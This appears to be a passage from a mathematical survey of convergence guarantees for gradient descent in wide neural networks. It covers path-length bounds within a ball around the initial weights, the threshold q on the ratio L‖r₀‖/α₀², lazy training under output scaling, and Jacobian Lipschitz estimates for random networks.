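Adding this to the assumption for k steps proves the claim for k + 1 steps, which completes the induction. The last inequality is the gradient-flow inequality with ¼α in place of α, which explains the factor 4 in the radius.

In the one-weight model with target y, the theorem requires a radius R that satisfies R(1 − R) = 4|y|, which exists only when |y| is at most 1/16. For y = 0.05, the radius is about 0.276, the singular values in the ball lie between 0.724 and 1.276, and the largest allowed step size is about 0.307. At that step size, the theorem guarantees that the loss falls by at least 8% per step. In the actual run, the loss falls by roughly half per step, and the weight moves only 0.051, less than a fifth of the radius. The guarantee is loose because α and β describe the worst points in the ball, which the weight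 never reaches.

The bound on the path also limits which solution gradient descent finds. Let θ* be the solution closest to θ₀. It lies in the ball, because gradient descent finds a solution there, so ‖r₀‖ = ‖f(θ*) − f(θ₀)‖ ≤ β‖θ* − θ₀‖. Gradient descent therefore ends at most 4β/α times as far from θ₀ as the closest solution. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also show that a much smaller ball is not enough in general, and they prove a version for stochastic gradient descent with a modified potential.

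### A one-point shortcut and its repair

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, use the bootstrap argument to show that the tangent kernel of a wide, fully connected network barely changes during training. They prove Theorem G.2, on gradient flow, by a first-exit argument. They suppose that the weights reach the edge of a small ball at some first time, bound the distance travelled until then, and find that it is less than the radius.

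Their proof of Theorem G.1, on gradient descent, is by induction and uses the cruder bound on the path. Let m be the width of the hidden layers, R₀ a bound on the initial error, and λ the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel JJᵀ/m in the limit of infinite width, where J is the Jacobian. The step size is η₀/m, and J has norm at most K√m on the ball. If the error after j steps is at most (1 − η₀λ/3)ʲR₀, then step j + 1 has length at most (η₀K/√m)(1 − η₀λ/3)ʲR₀. Summing this geometric series over all steps gives 3KR₀/(λ√m), which is the radius of the ball.

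To continue the induction, Lee and colleagues write the change in the residual as J(θ̃ₖ)(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ), where θ̃ₖ is a point on the segment between θₖ and θₖ₊₁. This applies the one-point mean value theorem to a vector with one entry for every output on every training example. Such a point need not exist, as the circle example shows.

The repair is to put the averaged Jacobian J̄ₖ in the place of J(θ̃ₖ). The rest of the proof uses only two facts about J(θ̃ₖ): its norm is at most K√m, and it differs from J(θ₀) by at most K√m times the radius of the ball. Lee and colleagues' Lemma 1, which bounds the Jacobian and its rate of change on the whole ball, provides both facts for every point of the segment. An average of matrices that satisfy such bounds satisfies them too, so

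‖J̄ₖ‖ ≤ K√m and ‖J̄ₖ − J(θ₀)‖ ≤ K√m · 3KR₀/(λ√m) = 3K²R₀/λ.

The inequality that the induction needs, ‖I − ηJ̄ₖJₖᵀ‖ ≤ 1 − η₀λ/3, then follows with the same constants and the same width requirement as before, at least (18K³R₀/λ²)², so the theorem is correct as stated. The repair requires the lemma to hold at every point of the ball, because bounds at the iterates θₖ alone would not control the Jacobians between them.

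Lee and colleagues remark that their theorems extend to any architecture whose tangent kernel converges to a positive definite limit and whose Jacobian satisfies Lemma 1. The repair adds no further conditions, so this extension also remains valid.

### Chatterjee's criterion

The proof for gradient flow does not depend on the square loss. Let ℒ be any loss that is never negative and has continuous second derivatives. Let A be the infimum of ‖∇ℒ‖²/ℒ over all points of the closed ball of radius R where ℒ is not zero. In the version of the paper dated 21 September 2026, Chatterjee proves that gradient flow converges to a point of zero loss inside the ball if, for some R,

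4ℒ(θ₀) < R²A.

Chatterjee writes this condition as 4f(x₀) < r²α(x₀, r), where f is the loss, x₀ is the starting point and r is the radius. Here α(x₀, r) is the constant A, not a singular value. The loss at time t is then at most e^(−At)ℒ(θ₀).

The criterion says that the longest possible path is shorter than the radius. To see this, replace ‖r‖ in the earlier proof by √ℒ. Along the flow,

d√ℒ/dt = −‖∇ℒ‖²/(2√ℒ) ≤ −½√A ‖∇ℒ‖,

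so the path has length at most 2√(ℒ(θ₀)/A). This is less than R exactly when 4ℒ(θ₀) < R²A. Chatterjee obtains the same bound by a longer route, through the exponential decay of the loss and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

For the square loss ℒ = ½‖r‖², the ratio ‖∇ℒ‖²/ℒ equals 2‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖², which is at least 2α². The left-hand side of the criterion is 2‖r₀‖². It therefore holds whenever 2‖r₀‖² < 2α²R², that is, whenever

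‖r₀‖ < αR,

where α is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian over the ball. Chatterjee divides the loss by the number of examples, but this changes both sides by the same factor. The condition is the one in the proof for gradient flow, and its radius is the one that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's general theorem approaches for small steps.

Chatterjee's criterion is more general. It covers losses other than the square loss, and even for the square loss it can hold where ‖r₀‖ < αR fails, because it depends only on the residuals that occur in the ball and not on the worst direction. For example, if the training set contains the same example twice with the same target, the Jacobian has two equal rows, so α = 0. But the two residuals are also always equal, and the gradient vanishes only if the derivative of the output or the residual is zero, so the constant A can still be positive.

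For gradient descent Chatterjee needs a step size, and this is where the larger ball comes in. Let ρ = 2√(ℒ(θ₀)/A)/R, which is less than 1 under the criterion, and choose a positive ε < 1 − ρ. Let L₁ be the largest first partial derivative of the loss on the ball of radius R, in absolute value, and L₂ the largest second partial derivative on the ball of radius 2R. With p weights, the theorem allows

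η ≤ min(R/(L₁√p), 2ε/(L₂p)),

and the loss then shrinks by at least the factor 1 − (1 − ε)Aη at every step.

The proof is again by induction. Suppose the first k − 1 steps have stayed in the ball of radius R. To show that step k lowers the loss, Chatterjee expands the loss to second order along the segment from θₖ₋₁ to θₖ, which requires a bound on the second derivatives there. At this point θₖ might still lie outside the ball, but the first limit on η ensures that the step is no longer than R, so the segment lies in the ball of radius 2R, where L₂ applies. Once the loss is shown to fall, the path so far has length at most ρR/(1 − ε), which is less than R, so θₖ lies in the ball of radius R.

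Oymak and Soltanolkotabi avoid the larger ball because the remaining error guarantees room for the next step. Chatterjee's proof can avoid it too, by applying the first-exit argument within a single step. Follow the segment from θₖ₋₁ towards θₖ, and stop at the edge of the ball of radius R if the segment reaches it. Up to there, second derivatives on the smaller ball suffice, and they give for a step of any size up to η

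step length ≤ 2(√ℒ before − √ℒ after)/((1 − ε)√A).

These bounds add up to at most ρR/(1 − ε) for the whole path, so the stopping point lies strictly inside the ball. The step therefore never reaches the edge, and the proof no longer needs L₁ or the radius 2R.

The factor p in the second limit is a bigger drawback in practice. It appears because Chatterjee bounds the norm of the Hessian by p times its largest entry. For a network with a million weights, this can make the allowed step size up to a million times smaller than bounding the norm directly would. Chatterjee applies the criterion to fixed-width networks with linearly independent training inputs.

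### Older forms of the argument

The idea of confining the path is much older than the theory of wide networks. Polyak's 1963 theorem already required the inequality and a Lipschitz gradient only on a ball around the starting point, with a radius large enough for the initial loss. Later accounts usually give the result in its global form, as does the survey *About some works of Boris Polyak on convergence of gradient methods* (2023).

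Łojasiewicz's inequality generalizes the PL inequality by allowing other exponents, as *Adaptive Variant of the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Convex Optimization Problems* (2023) notes. Near a critical point with loss ℒ*, it states that ‖∇ℒ‖ ≥ c(ℒ − ℒ*)ᵃ for some c > 0 and some a between 0 and 1. The PL inequality is the case a = ½. The earlier calculation, with √ℒ replaced by (ℒ − ℒ*)^(1−a), shows that the flow's path has length at most (ℒ(θ₀) − ℒ*)^(1−a)/(c(1 − a)) while the flow stays in the region and the loss stays above ℒ*. A flow that starts close enough to the critical point, with a loss close enough to ℒ*, therefore cannot leave the region unless the loss drops below ℒ*. This is Łojasiewicz's trapping argument, and Chatterjee notes that it closely resembles the proof of the criterion.

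Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses for gradient descent*, prove a version for gradient descent with a general exponent. Their ball, of radius R, is centred on a local minimum ϑ and not on the initial weights. They assume that the gradient is Lipschitz on the ball with constant S, that the step size is at most 1/S, and that

‖θ₀ − ϑ‖ + 2C(ℒ(θ₀) − ℒ(ϑ))^(1−a)/(1 − a) < R/(1 + ηS),

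where C = 1/c. The left-hand side bounds the distance from ϑ to any iterate that the run has reached without leaving the ball.

Dividing by 1 + ηS leaves room for one more step. The gradient is zero at ϑ, so at distance d from ϑ its length is at most Sd, and the next step ends at most (1 + ηS)d from ϑ. If all iterates so far are within R/(1 + ηS) of ϑ, the next one is therefore still in the ball. Since ηS is at most 1, it is enough to keep the iterates within R/2 of ϑ.

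Centring the ball on a minimum makes this margin easy to obtain, but the theorem must then assume that the minimum exists and that training starts near it. Jentzen and Riekert handle the second assumption by restarting from many independent random weights. The probability that at least one run starts close enough to ϑ tends to 1 as the number of restarts grows, but their result doesn't bound the number needed to reach a given probability.

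## How large must the ball be?

The proof for gradient flow needs a radius of at least ‖r₀‖/α, where α is a lower bound on the singular values of J over the ball. But a larger ball generally has a smaller α, which requires a larger radius. For some starting points, no radius satisfies this bound.

### How far away the solutions are

If J has norm at most β on a ball, the outputs change by at most β per unit of movement there. To fit the data they must change by ‖r₀‖, so every solution in the ball lies at least ‖r₀‖/β from θ₀. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove this in their Theorem 2.3, in the more general form

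‖r(θ)‖ + β‖θ − θ₀‖ ≥ ‖r₀‖.

If α = 1, β = 10 and ‖r₀‖ = 5, no solution is closer than 0.5 to the initial weights, and a ball of radius 5 suffices for gradient flow. The second radius is always β/α times the first.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi use linear regression to show that the distance from the initial weights to the nearest solution can be as small as ‖r₀‖/β or as large as ‖r₀‖/α. In linear regression, the Jacobian is the data matrix at every θ. Suppose the rows of this matrix are orthogonal, the shortest of length α and the longest of length β. If the initial outputs are wrong only on the example with the shortest row, the nearest solution is ‖r₀‖/α away. If they are wrong only on the example with the longest row, it is ‖r₀‖/β away. The distance depends on the direction of the residual, so a theorem that uses only α, β and ‖r₀‖ cannot guarantee a solution in any ball of radius smaller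 than ‖r₀‖/α.

More training data makes the problem harder. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi note that the initial error grows like √n for independent examples, and each new row of J can only lower α and raise β.

### The worst point of the ball: q at most 1/4

The Jacobian Lipschitz constant L limits how fast α can fall. If a matrix changes by a matrix of norm ε, each of its singular values moves by at most ε. At distance R from θ₀, the smallest singular value is therefore at least α₀ − LR, and the condition Rα ≥ ‖r₀‖ holds if

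R(α₀ − LR) ≥ ‖r₀‖.

The left-hand side is largest at R = α₀/(2L), where it equals α₀²/(4L). A suitable radius exists exactly when ‖r₀‖ is at most this value, which means that

q = L‖r₀‖/α₀² ≤ 1/4.

Equality is allowed because the error is still positive at any finite time, which keeps the path strictly shorter than ‖r₀‖/α.

This condition comes from work on nonlinear equations rather than the theory of neural networks. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, study systems with fewer equations than unknowns, starting from a point where the outputs are zero. Their Theorem 1 assumes a lower bound μ on the singular values over a whole ball and gives a solution within ‖y‖/μ of the starting point. They remark that L is often easy to estimate but μ is not, and that a bound at a single point is much simpler to check. Their Theorem 2 therefore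 assumes a bound μ₀ only at the starting point, and requires ‖y‖ < μ₀²/(4L) and a ball of radius μ₀/(2L), the same threshold and radius found above.

Each step in their proof moves a small fraction of the way along the shortest vector that solves the linearised equations, instead of following gradient descent. In the limit of small steps, the step lengths add up to at most ‖y‖/μ, so the radius ‖r₀‖/α is not specific to gradient methods.

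Polyak and Tremba credit the earliest result of this kind to Graves. Graves's theorem compares the function with a fixed matrix A whose smallest singular value is μ. If the error of this linear approximation changes by at most C per unit of distance in a ball of radius ρ, with C < μ, there is a solution whenever ‖y‖ ≤ ρ(μ − C). Setting A = J(θ₀), ρ = R and C = LR gives the condition R(α₀ − LR) ≥ ‖r₀‖ again.

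L must also be valid throughout the ball. For a real network, L usually grows with the radius, so a complete proof fixes a radius, finds an L that is valid on that ball, and then checks that the path stays inside it.

### Integrating along the path: q at most 1/2

The bound above treats the whole path as if it ran along the edge of the ball, where the Jacobian may be at its worst. But the path starts at the centre, where the smallest singular value is α₀, and gets worse only gradually. Let ℓ be the length of the path so far. The weights are at most ℓ from θ₀, so as long as ℓ is below α₀/L, gradient flow satisfies

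d‖r‖/dt ≤ −(α₀ − Lℓ) dℓ/dt.

Integrating from the start gives

‖r‖ ≤ ‖r₀‖ − α₀ℓ + ½Lℓ².

The left-hand side is never negative. If q < 1/2, however, the right-hand side is negative for every ℓ between the two roots (α₀/L)(1 ± √(1 − 2q)). Since ℓ starts at zero and grows continuously, it cannot jump over this gap, so

ℓ ≤ (α₀/L)(1 − √(1 − 2q)) = 2‖r₀‖ / (α₀(1 + √(1 − 2q))).

The path is therefore at most 2‖r₀‖/α₀ long. The smallest singular value stays at least α₀√(1 − 2q), and the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−α₀²(1−2q)t).

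The factor of two between the thresholds is a ratio of areas under the line α₀ − Ls, plotted against the distance s. The line and the axes form a triangle of area α₀²/(2L), which is the largest error that the integrated bound can remove. The product R(α₀ − LR) is the area of a rectangle inside this triangle, and the largest such rectangle has half the triangle's area.

The table gives both radii as multiples of ‖r₀‖/α₀. The last column shows how much of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue at θ₀ is guaranteed to remain under the integrated bound.

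| q | Radius, worst point of the ball | Radius, integrated along the path | Share of the eigenvalue that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.17 | 50% |
| 0.4 | none | 1.38 | 20% |
| 0.5 | none | 2 | 0% |

At q = 1/2 exactly, the error still tends to zero, but the guarantee weakens from exponential decay to ‖r‖ ≤ 1/(1/‖r₀‖ + 2Lt).

For gradient descent, the threshold depends on the step size. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's Theorem 2.1 uses the radius 4‖r₀‖/α, so it requires R(α₀ − LR) ≥ 4‖r₀‖ and hence q ≤ 1/16. Short enough steps extend the guarantee to any q below 1/2, because gradient descent then follows gradient flow closely until the error is so small that Theorem 2.1 applies from that point. This argument gives no explicit bound on the step size.

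### Why 1/2 is the limit

The one-weight model f(θ) = θ − θ²/2, started at θ₀ = 0, has α₀ = 1 and L = 1, so q equals the size of the target. The model cannot fit targets above 1/2, so no theorem that uses only α₀, L and ‖r₀‖ can allow q to exceed 1/2. Assuming that a solution exists does not raise this threshold, because training also stops at θ = 1 if the model is changed to keep rising past that point.

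For the target 0.4, training succeeds although the worst-case condition fails. The integrated bound gives a path length of at most 0.553 and a kernel of at least 0.2, and it is exact because training reaches both values.

The same model also attains the lower limit on the distance. Since the norm of J grows by at most L per unit of distance, from its initial value β₀, a solution at distance d must satisfy ‖r₀‖ ≤ β₀d + ½Ld². Solving for d gives

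d ≥ (β₀/L)(√(1 + 2L‖r₀‖/β₀²) − 1).

The targets 0.2 and −0.2 have the same initial error, initial Jacobian and L, but training moves the weights a different distance to reach each one. It reaches 0.2 at distance 1 − √0.6 ≈ 0.225, the most the upper bound allows, because the function gets flatter along the way. It reaches −0.2 at distance √1.4 − 1 ≈ 0.183, the least the lower bound allows, because the function gets steeper.

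### The same constant in the Newton–Kantorovich theorem

Newton's method solves F(x) = 0 by repeatedly solving the linearised equation at the current point. In 1948 Leonid Kantorovich found a condition, checked mainly at the starting point, under which it converges. Ferreira and Svaiter (2012), in *Kantorovich's Theorem on Newton's Method*, state it for a continuously differentiable F whose derivative at x₀ is invertible. Let b and M be positive constants such that

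‖F′(x₀)⁻¹F(x₀)‖ ≤ b and ‖F′(x₀)⁻¹(F′(x) − F′(z))‖ ≤ M‖x − z‖ for all x and z in the domain.

The constant b bounds the length of the first Newton step. If 2bM ≤ 1, and the domain contains the closed ball around x₀ of radius

t* = (1 − √(1 − 2bM))/M,

then Newton's method converges to a solution in this ball, and the ball contains no other.

For a network with as many weights as examples, we can compare this with gradient flow by setting F = f − y. Then b = ‖r₀‖/α₀ and M = L/α₀ are valid constants, so bM = q. The condition becomes q ≤ 1/2, and t* becomes the bound on the path length derived above. The results agree because Ferreira and Svaiter's proof compares F with the scalar function ½Mt² − t + b, which is the quadratic in the integrated bound divided by α₀. When M = 1, setting this function to zero gives t − t²/2 = b, the equation of the one-weight model.

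When 2bM < 1, Newton's method roughly squares the error at every step, while gradient flow shrinks it at a fixed rate. Newton's method also has a weaker condition on some problems, because multiplying F by an invertible matrix can change q but not b or M.

For example, take two separate copies of the one-weight model, multiply the output of the second by 0.1, and let the targets be 0.1 and 0.01. Each copy then has to move its weight by about 0.105. The constants for Newton's method are b ≈ 0.141 and M = 1, so 2bM ≈ 0.28 and the theorem applies. But α₀ is only 0.1, so q is about 10. Gradient flow still converges because the two copies train independently, though the second is about a hundred times slower. A large q therefore means only that gradient flow fails in the worst case allowed by α₀, L and ‖r₀‖.

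### Rescaling the weights

One can write the same network with initial weights of variance 1/m, or with initial weights of variance 1 and a factor of 1/√m inside the network. A useful test should not depend on this choice of scale.

Let θ = cφ and treat φ as the weights. The outputs and the residual stay the same. Each derivative gains a factor c, so α₀ becomes cα₀, and L, which compares derivatives per unit of distance, becomes c²L. The ratio becomes

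(c²L)‖r₀‖/(cα₀)² = q.

The radius shrinks by the factor c along with other distances, so the conclusion is the same. Changing the units of the outputs and targets together also leaves q unchanged, because it multiplies L, ‖r₀‖ and α₀ by the same factor.

Rescaling all weights by a common factor c leaves q unchanged, but rescaling layers by different factors may change it. Suppose the network f = ab starts at a = b = 1. Then α₀² = 2 and L = 1, so q = ‖r₀‖/2. If we instead write a = 10a′ and train a′ and b, the initial function is the same, but α₀² = 101 and L = 10, so q ≈ 0.1‖r₀‖. Gradient descent also follows a different path, because rescaling one layer changes the layers' relative learning rates.

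### Making q small by scaling the output

Now multiply the output by a number s and leave the targets as they are. The Jacobian and L both grow by the factor s. If the output at θ₀ is zero, the initial error remains ‖y‖, and the ratio becomes

(sL)‖y‖/(sα₀)² = q/s.

Any smooth model with α₀ > 0 and zero initial output therefore passes the test once s is large enough, whatever its width. The one-weight model cannot reach the target 0.6 with s = 1. With s = 10 it only needs θ − θ²/2 = 0.06, which holds at θ ≈ 0.062, where the kernel is still 88% of its initial value. The step size must be about s² times smaller, because the kernel is s² times larger.

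A small q also makes training almost linear. Along the path, J changes by at most Lℓ ≤ (1 − √(1 − 2q))α₀, which is about qα₀ when q is small. The outputs differ from their linear approximation at θ₀ by at most ½Lℓ² ≤ 2q‖r₀‖. The weights move by at most 2‖y‖/(sα₀), so as s grows they move less and the model behaves more like a linear one. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training and argue that it results from a choice of scale, often implicit, and not specifically from having many weights.

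They find their criterion by comparing two effects of a single small gradient step, the relative drop in the loss and the relative change in the Jacobian. Training is lazy when the loss drops much faster than the Jacobian changes. For the square loss this holds if

κ = L‖r₀‖/β₀²

is much smaller than 1, where β₀ is the norm of J(θ₀) and L is the size of the second derivative there. Since κ has the largest singular value where q has the smallest, q = κ(β₀/α₀)². With β₀/α₀ = 10, a reassuring κ of 0.01 means q = 1, which is too large for the guarantee. A small κ ensures only that the model stays close to its linear approximation for a limited time. In their Theorem 2.3, the gap after the equivalent of K steps is at most K²κ times the initial error, with constants taken over a ball.

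Chizat and colleagues do use the smallest singular value to prove convergence to zero error. Their Theorem 2.4 covers any smooth, strongly convex loss. For the square loss, it requires ‖f(θ₀)‖ ≤ C and s > ‖y‖/C, with C = α₀³/(32β₀L). The integrated bound requires only ‖f(θ₀)‖ + ‖y‖/s ≤ α₀²/(2L), a condition weaker by a factor of about 8β₀/α₀.

The initial output matters because scaling enlarges it too. The ratio is L‖f(θ₀) − y/s‖/α₀², so if f(θ₀) is not zero, the ratio tends to L‖f(θ₀)‖/α₀² instead of zero as s grows. Chizat and colleagues describe two ways to make the initial output zero. One is to train f(θ) − f(θ₀), which has the same Jacobian as f(θ). The other is to duplicate every hidden neuron and give the copy the opposite output weight, so that their outputs cancel at the start. Their derivatives do not cancel, because the copies have separate weights. The kernel is twice that of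 the network before duplication, and L does not increase.

Chatterjee combines both ingredients in a network of fixed width. All first-layer weights and all biases start at zero, which makes the output zero, and the weights of the intermediate layers are positive, so their products cannot cancel. Large output weights then increase the derivatives with respect to the first layer without changing the initial error, and the convergence criterion holds once these weights are large enough.

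Enlarging the initial weights can have the same effect as multiplying the output. In a network with D layers, no biases, and an activation such as ReLU, for which scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, multiplying all weights by λ multiplies the output by λᴰ. For example, doubling the initial weights of a three-layer network multiplies its output by 8. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) proves that training from the enlarged weights with step size ηλ² is exactly equivalent to training from the original weights with output multiplier λᴰ and step size η.

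For example, the network f = ab, started at (λ, 0) with target 1, has initial output zero, α₀ = λ and L = 1, so q = 1/λ². At λ = 2, q is 1/4, and the bounds imply that training ends at a distance between 0.449 and 0.586 from the initial weights. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so it ends at about (2.058, 0.486), a distance of 0.489 from the initial weights.

### Initial scale and width

Width can have the same effect as s, even when s is not set explicitly. Chizat and colleagues consider a two-layer network whose output is c times a sum over m neurons with independent random weights, where each neuron's output has mean zero. They show that the expected value of κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(mc). The 1/√m term comes from the initial output, which is small relative to the scale of the model because the neurons' outputs have random signs and mostly cancel. With c = 1/√m, both terms vanish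 as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. With c = 1/m, the second term stays constant, and the neurons can still move however wide the network is.

Li, Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint*, extend this to deep networks with smooth activations, where each layer's random weights may have a different standard deviation. They write the output as a scale s times the output of a normalised network, where s is the product over all layers of √m times the layer's standard deviation, and m is the width. Their Theorem 1 assumes that s grows like a positive power mᵃ and that no two training inputs are parallel. For large enough m, gradient flow then drives the training error to zero exponentially fast with high probability. The relative change of every layer's weights tends to zero as m grows. Whether this happens depends only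 on s, not on how it is divided among the layers.

The usual tangent-kernel scaling corresponds to a = ½, so Li and colleagues show that training is also lazy when the scale grows much more slowly. But the width they require grows with 1/a. One of their conditions is that m be of order (n/λ)^(2/a), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of certain normalised kernels in the infinite-width limit. The exponent is 4 for a = ½ and 20 for a = 0.1. The mean-field scaling corresponds to a = 0, and under it the weights of a two-layer network move substantially even at infinite width.

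The learning rate also matters. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the boundary between lazy training and feature learning at infinite width as a relation among initial scale, learning rate and width.

A small q makes convergence easy to prove but does not make the trained model better. Chizat and colleagues found that image classifiers lost accuracy as they increased s. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) derives the trade-off for linear models whose coefficients are products of weights. A larger initial scale makes the loss converge faster, while a smaller one favours sparse solutions, which generalise better when the true coefficients are sparse.

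## How is a bound at one point carried to every point of the ball?

In the ratio q = L‖r₀‖/α₀², α₀ and ‖r₀‖ can be measured at the initial weights θ₀, but the Jacobian Lipschitz constant L has to hold throughout the ball. Given L, a short inequality extends the singular-value bounds from θ₀ to every other point in the ball. For a random network, proving that a given value of L holds is harder, because the proof has to cover weights that depend on the random draw.

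The proofs below need an activation σ whose derivative σ′ is bounded and Lipschitz, such as tanh. ReLU needs a different argument because its derivative jumps at zero and so is not Lipschitz.

### Weyl's inequality

The bound α₀ − LR, used above to find the radius, comes from Weyl's inequality, which limits the change in each singular value to the norm of the change in the matrix. For the smallest singular value of the Jacobian the proof takes one line. For every vector u of length 1,

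‖J(θ)ᵀu‖ ≥ ‖J(θ₀)ᵀu‖ − ‖(J(θ) − J(θ₀))ᵀu‖ ≥ α₀ − ‖J(θ) − J(θ₀)‖,

and the smallest singular value of J(θ) is the minimum of the left-hand side over u. Reversing the signs gives the upper bound. So if J changes by at most L per unit of movement, all singular values of J in the ball of radius R lie between

α₀ − LR and β₀ + LR.

No probability enters this step. The inequality holds at all points of the ball at once, including those that training reaches.

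*Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) uses R = α₀/(2L), as Polyak and Tremba did. (The 2021 paper writes μ, ν and β for α₀, β₀ and L.) The singular values then stay between α₀/2 and β₀ + α₀/2, which is at most 3β₀/2. The paper combines this with a bound of order β₀‖r₀‖/α₀² on the path length, so its convergence theorem requires q to be below a constant times α₀/β₀. The thresholds 1/4 and 1/2 derived earlier lack this factor because they use the smaller path-length bound ‖r₀‖/α.

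Suppose α₀ = 0.5, β₀ = 3, L = 0.05 and R = 2. Then LR = 0.1, and the singular values stay between α = 0.4 and β = 3.1 throughout the ball. The smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is 0.25 at the centre and at least 0.16 elsewhere. Since Rα = 0.8, gradient flow fits the data from any initial error below 0.8 without leaving the ball. For gradient descent, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's radius 4‖r₀‖/α limits the initial error to 0.2. At their largest step size, 1/(2 · 3.1²) ≈ 0.052, the loss halves within 167 steps. Enlarging the ball to R = 5 lowers α to 0.25 but raises Rα to 1.25, its maximum for these values of α₀ and L.

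### One random matrix and all its neighbours

To prove a value of L, take a fully connected network with D layers and, to keep the formulas short, no biases. For an input x₀, each hidden layer computes

hₗ = Wₗxₗ₋₁ and xₗ = σ(hₗ),

and the output is W_D x_(D−1). The hidden layers have width m. In the standard parameterisation, the entries of every weight matrix after the first are independent normal variables with variance 1/m.

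Let δₗ be the derivative of the output with respect to hₗ, the signal back-propagated to layer l. The derivative of the output with respect to Wₗ is the outer product δₗxₗ₋₁ᵀ, whose norm is ‖δₗ‖‖xₗ₋₁‖. Bounds on the activations and back-propagated signals, and on how fast they change with the weights, therefore give bounds on J and L. Computing the activations and signals involves multiplying by weight matrices, so the first step is to bound the norms of these matrices.

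Lee and colleagues use the standard theorem that an m × m matrix of independent standard normal variables has norm at most 2√m + t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/2). After division by √m, a weight matrix W at θ₀ has norm at most 2 + t/√m with the same probability. For m = 10,000 and t = 50, the bound is 2.5 and the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

The norm of W is the largest length of Wu over all unit vectors u, including those that depend on W. For a fixed u, the length of Wu is close to 1, and choosing the worst u only doubles it. In the earlier example of a single Gaussian vector, choosing the worst direction increased the projection a hundredfold.

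If the weights move by a Euclidean distance of at most R, no weight matrix changes by more than R in norm, because the norm of a matrix never exceeds the Euclidean length of its list of entries. By the triangle inequality, every weight matrix at every point of the ball has norm at most 2 + t/√m + R.

Hoeffding's inequality covers only one fixed shift at a time, whereas this argument covers all shifts of length up to R, however they depend on the draw. The random event concerns only the matrices at θ₀, and if this event occurs, the triangle inequality gives the bound for every such shift.

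### Through the layers

Suppose all weight matrices after the first have norm at most 3 throughout the ball, σ(0) = 0, and σ and σ′ both have Lipschitz constant at most 1, as tanh does. The first layer's activations have length of order √m. Each later hidden layer multiplies that length by at most 3, so ‖xₗ‖ ≤ K₁√m in every layer, where K₁ depends on the depth but not on the width.

The next step compares two points θ and θ̃ of the ball, with tildes marking quantities at θ̃. The inputs to layer l differ by

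hₗ − h̃ₗ = Wₗ(xₗ₋₁ − x̃ₗ₋₁) + (Wₗ − W̃ₗ)x̃ₗ₋₁.

At each layer, the difference from the layer below grows by at most a factor of 3, and the change in the layer's own weights adds at most K₁√m‖θ − θ̃‖. By induction from the input upwards, the activations and the hₗ change by at most a constant times √m‖θ − θ̃‖.

The back-propagated signals go the other way, starting at the output. They satisfy

δₗ = σ′(hₗ) ⊙ bₗ, where bₗ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀδₗ₊₁

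and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each layer again multiplies the length by at most 3, so the length of δₗ is at most a constant. Together with the bound on the activations, this gives ‖J‖ ≤ K√m everywhere in the ball.

The change in δₗ is harder to control, because σ′(hₗ) changes too. This adds the term

(σ′(hₗ) − σ′(h̃ₗ)) ⊙ b̃ₗ,

whose length is at most ‖hₗ − h̃ₗ‖ times the largest entry of b̃ₗ. The factor ‖hₗ − h̃ₗ‖ can be of order √m‖θ − θ̃‖. A constant bound on the length of b̃ₗ is therefore not enough, since a vector of length 1 may have all of its length in one entry. The proof needs every entry to be of order 1/√m.

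Random initial weights provide this. In the last hidden layer, bₗ is the vector of output weights, which are m independent normal variables with variance 1/m. The largest of them is about √(2 log m/m), where log is the natural logarithm, and lower layers behave similarly. Now let the ball have radius C/√m for a constant C. Across this ball, bₗ changes by a vector of length of order C/√m, up to logarithms, so no single entry can change by more than that. The largest entry thus stays of order 1/√m up to a power of log m. The result is a bound for all pairs of points in the ball:

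‖J(θ) − J(θ̃)‖ ≤ K(log m)ᶜ √m ‖θ − θ̃‖,

where the exponent c depends only on the architecture.

Lee and colleagues' Lemma 1 is this statement without the logarithm. They call the estimates for δₗ and xₗ "not difficult to show" and mention induction over the layers. In *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) include the logarithm and note that the literature sometimes omits it.

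The logarithm cannot be dropped when the network has at least two hidden layers and normally distributed output weights. Suppose neuron k in the last hidden layer has one of the largest output weights, about √(2 log m/m), and only its incoming weights move, by a distance s in the direction of the activations below. Its input then changes by about s√m, so its derivative σ′ changes by order s√m. The change in the corresponding block of J is the product of this change, the output weight and the length of the activation vector, which is of order s√m · √(log m/m) · √m = s√(m log m). No constant K independent of m can bound this by Ks√m.

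The correction has little effect on the convergence theorem. The bound on ‖J‖ contains no logarithm, so the path length stays the same. The width threshold grows by a factor of (log m)²ᶜ, and the bound on the change in the kernel grows by a factor of (log m)ᶜ. Since (log m)ᶜ/√m still tends to zero, gradient descent converges for all sufficiently large widths.

L may be pessimistic for gradient descent, because it describes the worst pair of points in the ball and gradient descent does not usually move one neuron alone. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The proof bounds the relative change of the kernel by order 1/√m, but the measured change was closer to 1/m. This is only indirect evidence that L is pessimistic, because the lemma does not cover ReLU networks.

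Some training objectives require control of more than the Euclidean norm. *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* (Kim and Yang, 2024) adds a penalty on the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which makes the network less sensitive to changes in the input. The proof has the usual two steps, but it has to bound the change of each weight matrix in three norms: the Euclidean norm, the largest absolute column sum and the largest absolute row sum. A small Euclidean norm doesn't guarantee small row sums. For example, a matrix with a single nonzero row, whose m entries all equal s/√m, has Euclidean norm s and row sum s√m.

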